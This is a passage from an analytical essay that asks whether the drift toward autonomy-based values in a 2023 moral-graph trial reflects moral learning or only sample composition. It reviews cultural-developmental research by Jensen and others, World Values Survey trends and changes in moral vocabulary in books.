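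Different beliefs about spirits or the afterlife are a much less likely explanation here. Both groups could see that someone needed help, but they disagreed about whether a person is free to refuse it. In related work by Miller and her colleagues, Indians also favoured interference or punishment where Americans saw a right to choose.

This complicates even the best candidate for an upgrade toward Autonomy. The invented daughter who adopted "Giving care freely" replaced her father's permission with her own agreement. Many Americans would probably see this as growth, because care means more to them when the carer has chosen it. Shown the same two cards, an Indian who regards the help as owed might object that she has turned a duty into a favour she could withdraw.

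### Religious divides within a country

The comparison by Miller and her colleagues suggests that nationality is what matters, but Jensen's interviews with religious liberals and conservatives point to a division within each country. In *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen (1998) found that among middle-aged adults in both India and the United States, liberals relied more on Autonomy and conservatives more on Divinity, with no such gap on Community.

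The conservatives resembled each other even where their doctrines differed. When Jensen asked about suicide by the terminally ill, a Hindu said that a man who ended his life would not be reincarnated, and an American said that such a man would lose part of his eternal reward.

Jensen still reports a national difference, with American liberals tending more than Indian liberals toward what she calls "hyperindividualism". People who share an ethic can also reach different verdicts. Waldron notes that conservative Christians in Jensen's research uniformly viewed suicide negatively, while a substantial minority of conservative Hindus viewed sati, the self-immolation of a widow, more positively. A large share of divinity reasons therefore does not show what people think God requires.

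According to Waldron, the orthodox Hindus came from the old town of Bhubaneswar and the liberal ones from a newer part of the same city. In *Culture wars*, Jensen also compared 60 fundamentalist with 60 mainline Baptists in the United States. A survey that recorded only nationality and denomination would have grouped all 120 together.

This matters for the 2023 trial because its sample, though balanced by age, sex and party, could still have had far too few religious conservatives. Davis and Robinson (1996), in *Are the Rumors of War Exaggerated?*, found in a national survey that Americans do not divide into religious camps with opposed positions on a broad range of issues. Party is therefore a poor substitute for religious outlook. It may be a worse one for Black Americans, among whom research cited by Waldron did not find the usual link between political orientation and moral concerns.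 The students and the poorer adults in Philadelphia could easily have voted for the same party, so a pollster who needed more Democrats could have filled the quota with either group.

Jensen found a division between people of the same faith, so counting Christians wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers would have to ask participants how they regard scripture, or whether God's law binds people who don't accept it. The findings from Brazil suggest asking about schooling as well.

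MGE limits how far an unbalanced sample could distort the graph, because participants judge stories close to their own cards. Many of those who voted on the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" were therefore probably believers, and secular voters may have had little to do with the resulting arrow. But liberal believers could have produced it on their own, and nothing published about the trial shows what kind of believers voted.

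### How a different crowd can reverse an arrow

An invented example shows how much the mix of voters can matter. Suppose that each religious conservative has a 30% chance of endorsing a story in which someone moves from Divinity to Autonomy, and each other voter has a 70% chance. The figures are reversed for stories that run from Autonomy to Divinity. Two towns hold the same vote, and an edge requires a simple majority.

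In the first town, 30% of voters are religious conservatives. The expected support for a move toward Autonomy is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

so 58% endorse it and the arrow goes into the graph. Only 42% endorse the opposite move, which fails. In the second town, 60% of voters are religious conservatives, and support for the move toward Autonomy falls to

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

This time it fails, and the opposite move succeeds with 54%.

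With enough voters on each story, a graph built from many such stories would have a net drift close to +1 in the first town and −1 in the second. Yet religious conservatives judge the same way in both towns, and so does every other group. The contrast looks extreme because the majority rule turns a 58% vote into an arrow and discards the 42% who disagreed. The stricter rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report, which removed an arrow if a substantial minority thought it ran the other way, would probably have removed these arrows from both graphs.

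The percentages are made up, and the real gap between religious groups could be much smaller. If conservatives endorsed such moves 55% of the time and everyone else 65%, the arrow would point the same way in both towns. No one has published votes from the trial broken down by religious outlook, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Where a value comes from

A defender of the graph can grant all of this and reply that the origin of a belief does not show it to be false. Most people who believe that the Earth goes round the sun learned it at school, and they are right, even though in medieval Europe they would almost certainly have learned the opposite. Americans who think slavery is wrong because they grew up hearing so are right too. Perhaps a liberal upbringing helps people notice the drawbacks of obedience, as an astronomy course helps them understand the night sky.

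The reply is sound, and Shweder has no reason to reject it. He counts freedom and individual rights among the real goods, so he thinks a voter who values them is right about something important. If cultural origins discredited a value, they would also discredit the values people hold in Bhubaneswar, and perhaps Shweder's own pluralism. *The cultural psychology of morality* (Heasman, 2015), a report on one of Shweder's lectures, describes anthropologists and psychologists as themselves rooted in a liberal ethic. Respect for other ways of life may owe much to that background.

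A belief that comes from someone's upbringing is more doubtful if they would have held it whether or not it was true. The astronomy student can escape this problem because people who never took the course can also check the evidence for the Earth's orbit. A voter could escape it in a similar way by explaining what the old value protected and how the new one still protects it, in terms that someone who lives by the old value would recognise. In the trial, a voter with such an explanation and one who merely found the story appealing would both have answered yes.

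### What agreement within one culture is worth

A majority vote is strong evidence of an improvement only if the same crowd would probably have voted differently had the change not been an improvement. Suppose that American voters would endorse 85 out of every 100 moves toward Autonomy that really are gains in wisdom, but also 75 out of every 100 that are not. Someone who begins with no idea whether a particular move is a gain, and so puts the chance at 50%, then learns that the Americans endorsed it. The chance rises to

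0.85 / (0.85 + 0.75) ≈ 0.53

or 53%. The vote has barely changed anything, even though it went the right way in most of the cases where there was a gain.

Now suppose that a crowd of conservative Hindus would endorse 40 out of every 100 real gains of this kind, and only 10 out of every 100 changes that are not gains. They miss most of the real gains, so in one sense they are worse judges. But if they endorse the move, the chance that it is a gain rises from 50% to

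0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80

or 80%. Their approval counts for more because they rarely give it to a move in this direction without good cause. By the same reasoning, a secular American crowd that endorsed a move from personal choice to religious duty would provide better evidence for that move than a crowd in the old town of Bhubaneswar.

Recruiting more people with the same outlook would not help much. A sample of 5,000 Americans would measure the American view more precisely than 500 did, but if the whole group leans one way, the larger sample would have the same bias.

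## Whether people reason more from autonomy as they grow up

Psychologists study how moral reasons change with age by interviewing children, adolescents and adults about the same issues and comparing the reasons each group gives. The comparison matters for a moral graph because Klingefjord and colleagues expect people's values to improve with experience. If the endorsed upgrades trace moral growth, they should resemble the changes people go through as they mature. A drift toward Autonomy would fit that idea if adults relied on autonomy reasons more than children do. If adults rely on them less, voters who favour such upgrades are endorsing a change that differs from the one people usually go through as they grow up.

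### A curve for each ethic

In *Through two lenses*, Jensen (2008) combined findings from Kohlberg's, Turiel's and several other research traditions into her cultural-developmental template. The template's three curves trace how much people use each ethic from childhood to adulthood.

The Autonomy curve begins early and stays fairly level, though the content of the reasoning changes with age. Young children in many cultures already object to harm and speak up for what they or someone else wants. Adolescents and adults still do this, but they also begin to talk consistently about individual rights and equity.

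People reason more from community as they grow from childhood through adolescence into adulthood and come to belong to more groups. A small child may mention the family's customs or interests. An older child also mentions friends and school, and by the end of adolescence many people also consider what holds a society together.

Divinity has the least research. Jensen expects children to give few divinity reasons in religions that describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and quite unlike human beings. She expects those reasons to increase sharply in adolescence, when people get better at abstract thought. Ceremonies such as confirmation and the bar mitzvah also give young people moral responsibility at about this age. Some Hindu families, by contrast, bathe, dress and feed the gods at home. Children in these families encounter the divine in daily chores, so they may give divinity reasons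 much earlier.

The template leaves open how high one curve lies above another, because that depends on the culture, as do some of the curves' shapes. Jensen (2018), in *The cultural-developmental approach to moral psychology*, says that whether an ethic emerges at all, when it emerges, and how its use develops from then on can all vary. For example, she expects Autonomy to decline somewhat with age where a religion teaches people to renounce self-interest.

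These curves show how often people use an ethic, not what share of their reasons it makes up. Suppose a girl gives two autonomy reasons and one community reason when she talks about divorce. Thirty years later she gives the same two autonomy reasons, two community reasons and one divinity reason. Her Autonomy curve is level, but Autonomy's share of her reasons has fallen from 67% to 40%. So if the other two ethics rise while the Autonomy curve stays level, people's mix of reasons shifts away from Autonomy as they grow up.

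### Presbyterians of three ages

In *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children*, Jensen and McKenzie tested the template on 120 members of two Presbyterian churches, one evangelical and one mainline, in a large East Coast metropolitan area. Over the past century or so, mainline Protestants have been more willing to reinterpret Christianity in the light of science and social change, while evangelicals have held more firmly to the authority of the Bible. The participants from each church were 20 children aged 7 to 12, 20 adolescents aged 13 to 18, and 20 adults aged 36 to 57.

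From earlier research on adults, Jensen and McKenzie knew that evangelicals rely mainly on Community and Divinity, and mainline Protestants on Autonomy and Community. They adjusted the three curves accordingly:

| Ethic | Prediction for evangelicals | Prediction for mainline Protestants |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low at every age, perhaps declining | High at every age |
| Community | Rises steadily to a high level in adulthood | Less common in childhood, then common |
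| Divinity | Low in childhood, rises sharply in adolescence, stays high | Rare at every age, and absent before adolescence |

A template that adapts to each culture could fit any result. Writing down the expected curves for each church reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the interviews had ended by 2004 and Jensen published the template four years later. One prediction failed, which at least shows that she and McKenzie didn't simply draw the curves to match their data.

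The interviewers met most people alone at home, out of their family's hearing. They asked about five public issues: giving money to panhandlers, physically punishing children, divorce, interracial marriage and capital punishment. They also asked each person to describe a private issue, an important experience that they thought involved a moral question. The subjects people chose included lying, drug use, friendship, racism and volunteering. After each judgement, the interviewers asked for all the person's reasons and what any moral term meant. If someone called an act harmful, they asked what kind of harm it did and to whom.

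Coders used Jensen's manual to sort 1,817 reasons into the three ethics. Two of them independently coded a fifth of the interviews, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.84).

### Autonomy's share falls in both churches

The next table gives the average number of reasons per person on each public issue. The last column is the autonomy figure divided by the total for all three ethics.

| Public issues | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | Autonomy's share |
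|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical children | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Evangelical adolescents | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Evangelical adults | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 20% |
| Mainline children | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 70% |
| Mainline adolescents | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 58% |
| Mainline adults | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 53% |

In both churches, the share of autonomy reasons is highest among children and lowest among adults. It falls steeply among the evangelicals and less steeply among the mainline Protestants, who still give autonomy reasons more than half the time in middle age.

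Children from the two churches sounded much alike. An evangelical child thought it better to give a panhandler food than money, because the panhandler might spend money on "something that's not good for them". This is an autonomy reason, since it concerns one person's health. But some evangelical children had already begun to use their church's language. A nine-year-old boy favoured giving "because God tells us to give things". Asked how well-off people could help the poor, he suggested food, a house and then a Bible. No mainline participant of any age suggested a Bible. A ten-year-old mainline girl argued instead from fairness, saying that a panhandler deserves as much as anyone and that Queen Elizabeth would be just as poor without her possessions.

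Jensen and McKenzie had expected Autonomy to decline only among the evangelicals, but it declined overall, and they found no reliable difference in the decline between the churches. Their analysis adjusted for family income and for the total number of reasons each person gave. The second adjustment matters a good deal because children gave fewer than 13 reasons per interview on average, while adolescents and adults gave between 16 and 17. Without it, the mainline adolescents used Autonomy exactly as often as the mainline children, so their use stayed level until adolescence, as the template predicts, and dropped only among adults.

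Reasoning from community increased from childhood to adolescence in both churches, but on public issues it kept increasing into adulthood only among the evangelicals. Reasoning from divinity rose sharply among the evangelicals, which Jensen and McKenzie had also predicted.

Autonomy's share fell more because older people gave more community and divinity reasons than because they gave fewer autonomy reasons. If the evangelical adults had given as many autonomy reasons as the children did, autonomy's share would still have been only 31%. The same calculation for the mainline adults gives 58%, so the added reasons account for most of the drop from the children's 70% to the adults' 53%.

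### What people say about their own lives

On private issues the averages look different:

| Private issue | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | Autonomy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical children | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Evangelical adolescents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 40% |
| Evangelical adults | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 37% |
| Mainline children | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Mainline adolescents | 1.59 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 56% |
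| Mainline adults | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.38 | 33% |

On private issues, autonomy's share again fell with age in both churches, but the gap between mainline and evangelical adults almost disappeared. The share was 33% among mainline adults and 37% among evangelical adults, compared with 53% and 20% on public issues.

Evangelical adolescents and adults spoke of God and scripture more when judging how everyone should behave than when judging themselves, while mainline adults did the reverse. Mainline adults rarely mentioned God when they discussed divorce or capital punishment, but one woman, describing a family decision she had made against her friends' advice, thought "in the eyes of God it was right for me to do". Evangelicals also appealed to community more on public issues, and mainline Protestants did so more on private ones. The mainline participants argued from rights and fairness mainly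 on public issues.

Jensen and McKenzie conclude that the churches differ less in which moral languages they know than in which one they think a whole society should share. Psychologists who studied only public issues could easily have missed this, and some had claimed that religious liberals have no language of divinity.

The private figures are less certain than the public ones because each rests on about 20 people with one issue apiece, rather than five. People also chose their own private issues, and adults probably chose different ones from children. An adult who talks about bringing up a teenager has more occasion to mention family duties than a child who talks about taking a toy. Jensen and McKenzie did not analyse the issues by age, though they cite earlier research in which the content of people's private issues made little difference to their reasoning.

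The MGE interview includes both kinds of question, first about advice for a stranger and then about the participant's own life. A mainline adult might well get an autonomy card if the chatbot based it on the opening of the conversation, but a community card if it used the rest. The difference could be large enough to change how a whole graph looks.

In earlier research on abortion, one of the three topics in the 2023 trial, Jensen found that evangelicals gave more autonomy reasons than they did on other public issues. She and McKenzie suggest that they may do so to reach Americans who don't share their faith. An evangelical who talks to a chatbot about the rights of the unborn child may therefore be putting a conviction about God into terms that a secular listener would accept, and the card would record only those terms.

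### Which autonomy reasons become less common

A follower of Kohlberg could accept these figures and deny that they count against Kohlberg's theory, since Autonomy covers both fear of punishment, at his lowest level, and respect for rights, at his highest. If children stop using only the low-level reasons as they grow up, a smaller share for Autonomy could be a sign of progress toward his highest level.

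Jensen and McKenzie counted each type of reason separately, so this can be partly tested. They combined eight types that concern the well-being and interests of oneself or others, seeking rewards, and avoiding punishment. Children gave 0.86 such reasons per issue, adolescents 0.69 and adults 0.52. This drop of 0.34 accounts for most of the overall decline in autonomy reasons, from 1.34 among children to 0.95 among adults.

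Some of this fits Kohlberg's theory well, but the eight types also include concern for other people's welfare. Another person's physical well-being was a common reason among children in both churches, but not in any older group. The child who worried about the panhandler's health was not being selfish, and Kohlberg would have no obvious cause to welcome the loss of that reason.

Rights and fairness, the reasons nearest to Kohlberg's top level, did not keep rising with age either. Children gave 0.33 of these reasons per issue, adolescents 0.43 and adults 0.26. The template is also slightly wrong here, because it implies that people noticeably use these reasons only from adolescence, but the children already used them. Mainline adolescents and adults often cited fairness on public issues, while among evangelical adults it was not a common reason for any issue.

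So at least in these two churches, middle-aged people did not reason more from rights than teenagers did. Kohlberg could reply that few people reach his top level, and that an average over ordinary churchgoers would hide those who do. This may be true, but then he can't use the ordinary course of growing up as evidence for where moral growth ends.

### India

The pattern changes outside the United States. *Moral reasoning among children in India* (Pandya, Jensen and Bhangaokar, 2023) studied 144 children in middle childhood and early adolescence, from richer and poorer families. The older children reasoned more from community than the younger ones and had a rich vocabulary of duty. The younger children already gave reasons based on divinity, as Jensen expects where religion is part of a child's daily routine.

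Richer children used Autonomy more than poorer ones, and used it differently. The richer children described people as independent, with thoughts and feelings of their own, while the poorer children's Autonomy reasons were about fear of physical punishment. Haidt's team found a similar gap between rich and poor in Brazil and Philadelphia, and here it appears well before adulthood.

For *The development of moral reasoning in urban, high‐social class families from Gujarat*, Pandya and Bhangaokar (2024) interviewed the same 72 young people in the city of Vadodara twice, about four and a half years apart. Jensen and McKenzie had not returned to the same people. The younger group was about 8 at the first interview and nearly 13 at the second, and the older group was between 11 and 12 at the first and nearly 16 at the second.

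These young people reasoned more from Autonomy during adolescence and gave more types of autonomy-based reasons. Their use of Community also rose between middle childhood and adolescence, and they appealed to duty at every age. Their use of Divinity was prominent in middle childhood but declined significantly by early adolescence.

This is the best evidence for growth toward Autonomy in research on the template, because it follows individuals over time and the researchers had predicted the rise. But the families were urban and well off, and the oldest participants were still at school. Community rose as well, so Autonomy's share of all reasons may have grown much less than its use did. Divinity declined, but the reasoning within it also changed. In middle childhood much of it was about avoiding punishment from God, while by adolescence God's authority and customary tradition had become more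 prominent. A believer could see this as a more mature form of the same ethic, so the decline is not simply a loss of faith.

### Thailand, Finland and China

Research in northern Thailand helps to separate the effect of age from that of surroundings. *The globalization and localization of moral values* reports a survey of 40 adolescents (average age about 17) and 40 parents, half from a rural community and half from a globalised city, using the Ethical Values Assessment questionnaire. Urban adolescents were the most likely to put Autonomy first and the least likely to put Community first. If youth alone explained this, rural adolescents should have resembled them more closely, so city life or contact with the wider world seems to matter as well.

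Interviews in the same region showed that young people can also keep an ethic but change what they connect it with. *Divinity Revised* reports that rural adolescents gave more divinity reasons than urban ones and tended to combine them with community reasons, while urban adolescents combined theirs with autonomy. A count of divinity reasons alone would not distinguish, to take an invented example, a teenager who explains a moral choice by saying her village has always honoured its temple from one who says that honouring it brings her peace of mind.

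A Finnish chapter in Jensen's 2015 volume covers 30 adolescents in Oulu, aged about 17. Ten were not religious, ten were ordinary Lutherans, and ten were Conservative Laestadians, members of a revivalist movement within the Lutheran Church that forbids television and birth control. Autonomy made up 14% of the Laestadians' reasons and nearly half of the other two groups' reasons, and those two groups hardly differed from each other.

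All 30 participants were the same age, so their answers can't show how anyone's reasoning develops. But communities can already differ widely before adulthood, and Divinity was dominant in the conservative one, as the template predicts. For every issue, the interviewer asked whether it would still be wrong if the Bible or the church did not forbid it, which probably encouraged religious answers. The Laestadians also used Community much less than the other participants, which the researcher had not expected, and much less than the American evangelicals did. Two conservative communities can therefore both have a high Divinity curve but quite different Community curves.

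Researchers in Turiel's tradition describe a change that seems to favour Autonomy. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (2025) summarises earlier findings that young people broaden their "personal domain" between late primary school and high school. This domain covers matters that no rule governs and that don't affect other people's interests, such as choosing friends or deciding how to spend free time.

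As children grow up, their personal domain can widen while the share of their moral reasons that appeal to autonomy falls. A fifteen-year-old who says that her choice of friends is nobody's business is treating that choice as outside morality. She may still think about duty and loyalty when a friend is in trouble. Her growing independence could support an upgrade from a parent's control to a child's own choice in matters like clothes and hobbies, but it supports that upgrade much less when the choice affects other people.

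### The twenties

The years after school may be an exception to the American pattern. Jensen and her colleagues expect that in cultures that give young adults time to try out jobs, partners and beliefs before settling down, people will move toward Autonomy in their twenties and later move back.

*Ideological Views in Emerging Adulthood*, by Arnett, Ramos and Jensen, is the evidence usually cited that people reason more from autonomy as they grow up. The researchers asked 140 Americans aged 20 to 29 what they would like to be able to say about their lives when they neared the end, and which values they thought were most important to pass on. Their answers drew on Autonomy and Community about equally, and on Divinity fairly rarely.

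This does not establish that reasoning from Autonomy rises with age, because everyone was in their twenties and there was no older or younger group to compare them with. If Autonomy and Community were about equal and Divinity made up some of the rest, Autonomy's share was a little under half. That is higher than the mainline adults' share on private issues and lower than their share on public ones. The questions were also quite different from those Jensen and McKenzie asked, and asking people what to pass on to the next generation encourages them to think beyond themselves.

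Jensen and McKenzie's own study can't fill the gap, because they interviewed nobody between 19 and 35. Their data would look the same whether Autonomy declined smoothly from 18 to 36 or rose sharply and then fell. These years matter for a moral graph because many voters are in this age range and others have recently left it. The sample for the 2023 trial matched the US population by age, so young adults can't have dominated it, but a crowd recruited at universities could easily have a different outlook than the same people would have twenty years later.

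### Age, generation and wisdom

Comparing people of different ages at one time does not show how any of them changed. The adults in the Presbyterian study were born between the mid-1940s and the late 1960s, and the children and adolescents mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Perhaps the adults had always used Autonomy less because they grew up in a less individualistic America, and the teenagers would keep reasoning the same way as they aged.

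This explanation is plausible for the difference between the adolescents and the adults, who were about 30 years apart, but much less so for the difference between the children and the adolescents. Only about five years separated those two groups, so, as Jensen and McKenzie point out, they probably don't belong to different generations. Yet on public issues, Autonomy's share was lower among the adolescents than among the children, by 23 percentage points for the evangelicals and 12 points for the mainline Protestants. These differences most likely reflect growing up.

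The Vadodara study avoids the problem of generations, but all its participants grew older during the same few years. A change in the life of the city, as well as their age, could therefore have affected their reasons.

Using an ethic more often with age also doesn't necessarily mean a person has become wiser. An evangelical boy who quotes scripture more at 16 than he did at nine may understand his faith better, or he may have learned what his church expects him to say. A mainline woman who talks less about rights at 45 than she did at 17 may have found that rights leave out too much, or she may have lived comfortably enough to forget why they matter. The reasons people give in an interview also depend on their vocabulary, and older people have more words for institutions and obligations. So the American figures don't show that Autonomy is less wise than the other ethics, and a rising share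 wouldn't have shown that it was wiser.

### The direction that growth predicts

MGE's voters were adults comparing values that adults might hold, so the changes between adolescence and adulthood are the most relevant to the moral graph. On public issues, Autonomy's share fell over that period by 5 percentage points among the mainline Presbyterians and 13 among the evangelicals. On private issues, it fell by 23 points among the mainline Presbyterians and 3 among the evangelicals. If a graph's edges reproduced these differences, the average change in autonomy share across its edges would lie between −0.03 and −0.23. Some of the decline may reflect differences between generations rather than changes with age.

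A graph with a clear drift toward autonomy would therefore run against the age pattern among these American churchgoers, though it would fit more easily with the findings from Vadodara. Use of the Ethic of Autonomy rises with age in some communities and falls in others, so people do not grow toward it as a general rule. The most consistent finding is that use of the Ethic of Community rises between childhood and adolescence, in both American churches and in both Indian studies. If upgrades mainly traced growth, we would expect many of them to bring in duties, relationships or the welfare of a group.

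People can often recognise a better argument than they would have thought of themselves, as students did when they ranked Kohlberg's stages. Someone who believes the drift is moral learning could therefore still argue that voters see the wisdom in a value that few adults live by. But they would have to show that those particular changes were gains, because they can no longer point out that people generally become more autonomous as they mature.

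The American data fit balancing, one part of MGE's definition of "wiser", better than they fit a drift in either direction. In balancing, a new value takes in more of what matters. Older participants gave more reasons than children and drew on more types of community reason, while keeping many of their autonomy reasons. In an invented case about divorce, a teenager's card might have two criteria, whether each partner is happy and whether either is being hurt. At 45, the same person still attends to both, and also to what the children need from the family as a whole and what the couple have promised each other. Autonomy's share of the card falls from 100% to 50%, although the person still cares about everything they cared about as a teenager.

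## Whether societies and converts move in one direction

Most people know one moral outlook far better than any other. Someone who defends a drift toward Autonomy as moral learning can therefore set aside how people ordinarily grow up and look at people who have known both a life of duty or faith and a life of personal choice. John Stuart Mill ranked pleasures this way, arguing that the better of two is the one preferred by people acquainted with both. If people who know both outlooks nearly always settle on personal choice, their preference supports the voters who endorse that change. The evidence comes from societies that have had decades of contact with other ways of life, and from individuals who have moved from one outlook to the other.

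### Twelve questions about freedom

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has repeatedly asked people in around a hundred countries what they value. Christian Welzel, a political scientist and former president of the association behind the survey, used twelve of its questions to build an index of what he calls emancipative values, which favour equal freedoms for everyone and a life free from outside domination. Each person's score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of their scores on four groups of three questions, as Welzel explains in the *Online Appendix* to *Freedom Rising* (2013). The last two columns compare each group with the three ethics.

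| Group | What the questions cover | Nearest match | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they should learn obedience | Autonomy against Community | Obedience may be owed to God as well as to parents |
| Gender equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs, make better political leaders and need university more | Autonomy | People may want jobs for men in order to protect families |
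| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are ever justifiable | Autonomy against Divinity | The answer is a verdict without a reason |
| Voice | Whether free speech and more say in government, at work and in communities are top national aims | Autonomy | Taking part in a community can also be a duty to it |

A man may accept divorce because he thinks quarrelling parents damage a family, which is a community reason. A woman may say abortion is never justifiable because it kills a child. Her reason is partly about an individual's welfare, but she scores zero on the question.

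The index covers duty almost only as obedience. None of the twelve questions is about caring for parents or standing by friends, so a country's score can rise even if its people feel just as obliged to their families as before. Religion falls mainly under a separate index of secular values, but that index also counts distrust of the army, the police and the courts as secular, so a devout person who distrusts the police would score as more secular than an equally devout person who trusts them.

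It is also doubtful that the twelve answers measure one thing. *Democracy without Democratic Values*, a rejoinder to Welzel and his colleague Ronald Inglehart, disputes that emancipative values form a coherent whole. Welzel found that all four groups of answers rose in eleven rich societies between the earliest and latest surveys. Lui (2016) followed East Asian and Western societies through six survey rounds and found that equality and choice generally rose, while child autonomy and voice changed erratically. The questions about raising independent children are among the closest to Shweder and Jensen's Autonomy, so a rising total may reflect tolerance and equality more than independence.

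### Where the scores have risen

Welzel's 2013 table covers 52 societies that took part over at least three rounds. Scores rose by 0.05 or more in 41 of them and changed by less than that in ten. Only China's score fell by that much, from 0.43 to 0.34. Sweden's score rose from 0.41 to 0.75, and the United States' from 0.34 to 0.51.

This support for a common direction is weaker than it looks because 31 of the 52 societies belong to what Welzel classes as the West, a group that includes Poland and other former communist countries. Turkey is the only one from his Islamic group, and Nigeria and South Africa are the only two from sub-Saharan Africa. Scores fell slightly in both Turkey and Nigeria.

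By 2021 Welzel was describing the trend as global. His *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021) relies partly on the fact that younger people tend to score higher. He argues that people form these values in youth and mostly keep them, so today's age differences reflect past changes. Suppose that 25-year-olds in some country now average 0.50 and 65-year-olds 0.40. On his reading, young people scored 0.40 forty years ago, and each new generation has moved the country upward. But a single survey can't rule out that scores drop as people age, in which case today's 65-year-olds may have scored 0.50 when they were 25 and nothing has changed.

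The *Online Appendix* (2022) to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, by critics of Welzel, uses repeated surveys to track change in countries with at least 15 years between the first survey and the latest. Scores rose in the countries that Freedom House, an organisation that rates political liberty, had called free in 1995. In the 29 that it had called partly free or not free, the average went from 0.35 to 0.36. Five of these countries gained 0.05 or more, with the largest rise in Colombia, from 0.29 to 0.43. Bangladesh, Egypt and Kyrgyzstan fell by at least 0.05, and the other 21 changed by less than 0.05.

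The critics also object that Welzel's method adds an automatic yearly increase to the generational one, which turns recorded declines in Bangladesh and Pakistan into rises. It even shows Spaniards becoming more emancipative in the decade after Franco took power. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) again describe a global generational shift in their reply, *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*. Where the surveys and the projection disagree, the surveys deserve more weight because they don't depend on the assumption that people's values stay fixed after youth.

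Welzel's account of how societies change creates a further difficulty for the learning view. He holds that people mostly keep the values of their youth, so a country changes chiefly because younger generations replace older ones. The United States and Turkey both scored 0.34 in their first surveys, so an American born in 1930 had plenty of adult experience of both the older and the newer climate. On Welzel's account, most people like this did not change their minds. The Americans who moved the average had grown up in the newer climate and knew the older one mainly by hearsay, so they are not the judges Mill had in mind, who know both from experience.

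### Growing further apart

Values can move in the same direction in every society while the differences between societies grow. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

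Other countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first World Values Survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Between 1981 and 2022, 406,185 people from 76 countries took part in seven survey rounds, with each country taking part at least twice. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and national averages spread further apart over time on 27 of them. The trend was modest, with a median correlation of 0.28 between the round and the spread. But the spread grew greatly on some questions, by 141% for the acceptance of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for teaching children obedience.

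Countries diverged most on the questions closest to Welzel's index (correlation 0.54). Questions that divide religious and traditional outlooks from secular ones showed no reliable pattern of this kind. The evidence for a growing split is therefore clearest on individual freedom and much weaker on sanctity. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved toward freedom, while Asia and Africa on average did not move. The spread grew mostly in the earlier rounds and then levelled off, so it may not keep growing.

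Huemer's argument from history depends on societies arriving at liberal views, and his examples, such as the abolition of slavery, cover centuries. Forty years of divergence can't refute a trend on that scale. But the divergence does count against the simpler idea that contact with another way of life is enough to win people over, since trade, travel and television expanded greatly in those decades. A defender can fairly reply that watching a way of life on a screen is not the same as living it, but that applies equally to Westerners who have seen arranged marriages only in films.

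These changes also suggest that any moral graph depends partly on when people vote. If Americans in the early 1980s had judged the same stories as the 2023 participants, they would probably have endorsed fewer moves from obedience or religious rules to personal choice. Unless people had become better judges by 2023, the arrows from that year would partly reflect when the vote took place.

### Moral words in a century of books

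Books cover the whole twentieth century, most of which had passed before surveys began. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked sets of moral words and word stems, 304 terms in all, in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. It scaled each term's frequency to make its peak year 100, then averaged the terms in each set, so that common words did not outweigh rare ones. Five of the sets come from moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed partly from Shweder's work.

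| Set of words | Nearest ethic | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Autonomy | Declined gently until about 1960, then rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Autonomy | Nearly flat, with a decline from the late 1970s |
| Ingroup | Community | Rose fairly steadily |
| Authority | Community | Declined until about 1950, peaked in the late 1960s, then fell |
| Purity | Divinity | Fell sharply until about 1980, then rose |

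Earlier researchers had found that books increasingly used first-person pronouns and other individualistic language. Wheeler and her colleagues found no matching shift in moral language. Purity words became less common for 80 years, which fits a move away from sanctity, but then the trend reversed. Ingroup words rose steadily, which counts against a move away from Community.

The word counts match the three ethics only loosely, because they do not show what writers thought of the words they used. Much of the peak in authority words came from terms such as "defy", "dissent" and "rebel", which admirers and critics of rebels both use. The ingroup set includes "family" and "nation" as well as "immigrant" and "terrorist". The fairness words did not rise and fall together, so their average means little. Most of the books came from university libraries, whose holdings may have included more and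 more scientific writing, and the collection mixes British, American and other authors.

Wheeler and colleagues tentatively link the rebound after 1980 to the conservative revival under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. If they are right, political change can bring a fading moral vocabulary back within a few years. Anyone who thinks people outgrow the language of purity would have to explain why English-speaking writers took it up again.

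### The newest surveys

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, the most recent large study, concerns manners more than morals. It covers 25,422 people in 90 societies and 150 everyday norms, meaning unwritten rules about what behaviour suits a situation. Turiel would class many of these rules as conventions. People who relax them leave more to personal taste, but may still give the same reasons as before when judging whether to help a brother or keep a promise. The study is therefore better evidence that the personal domain has widened than that people have moved toward the Ethic of Autonomy.

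New data on the older questions are coming. The World Values Survey began its eighth round in January 2024 and planned to continue it through 2026. The first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in December 2025. In Greece, diaNEOsis has already published results for 2025, which show more interest in politics than in the previous round, but Welzel's index doesn't include interest in politics, so this has little bearing on Autonomy. The most useful results will come from countries such as Bangladesh and Egypt, where another decline would be hard to dismiss as temporary.

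### People who change sides

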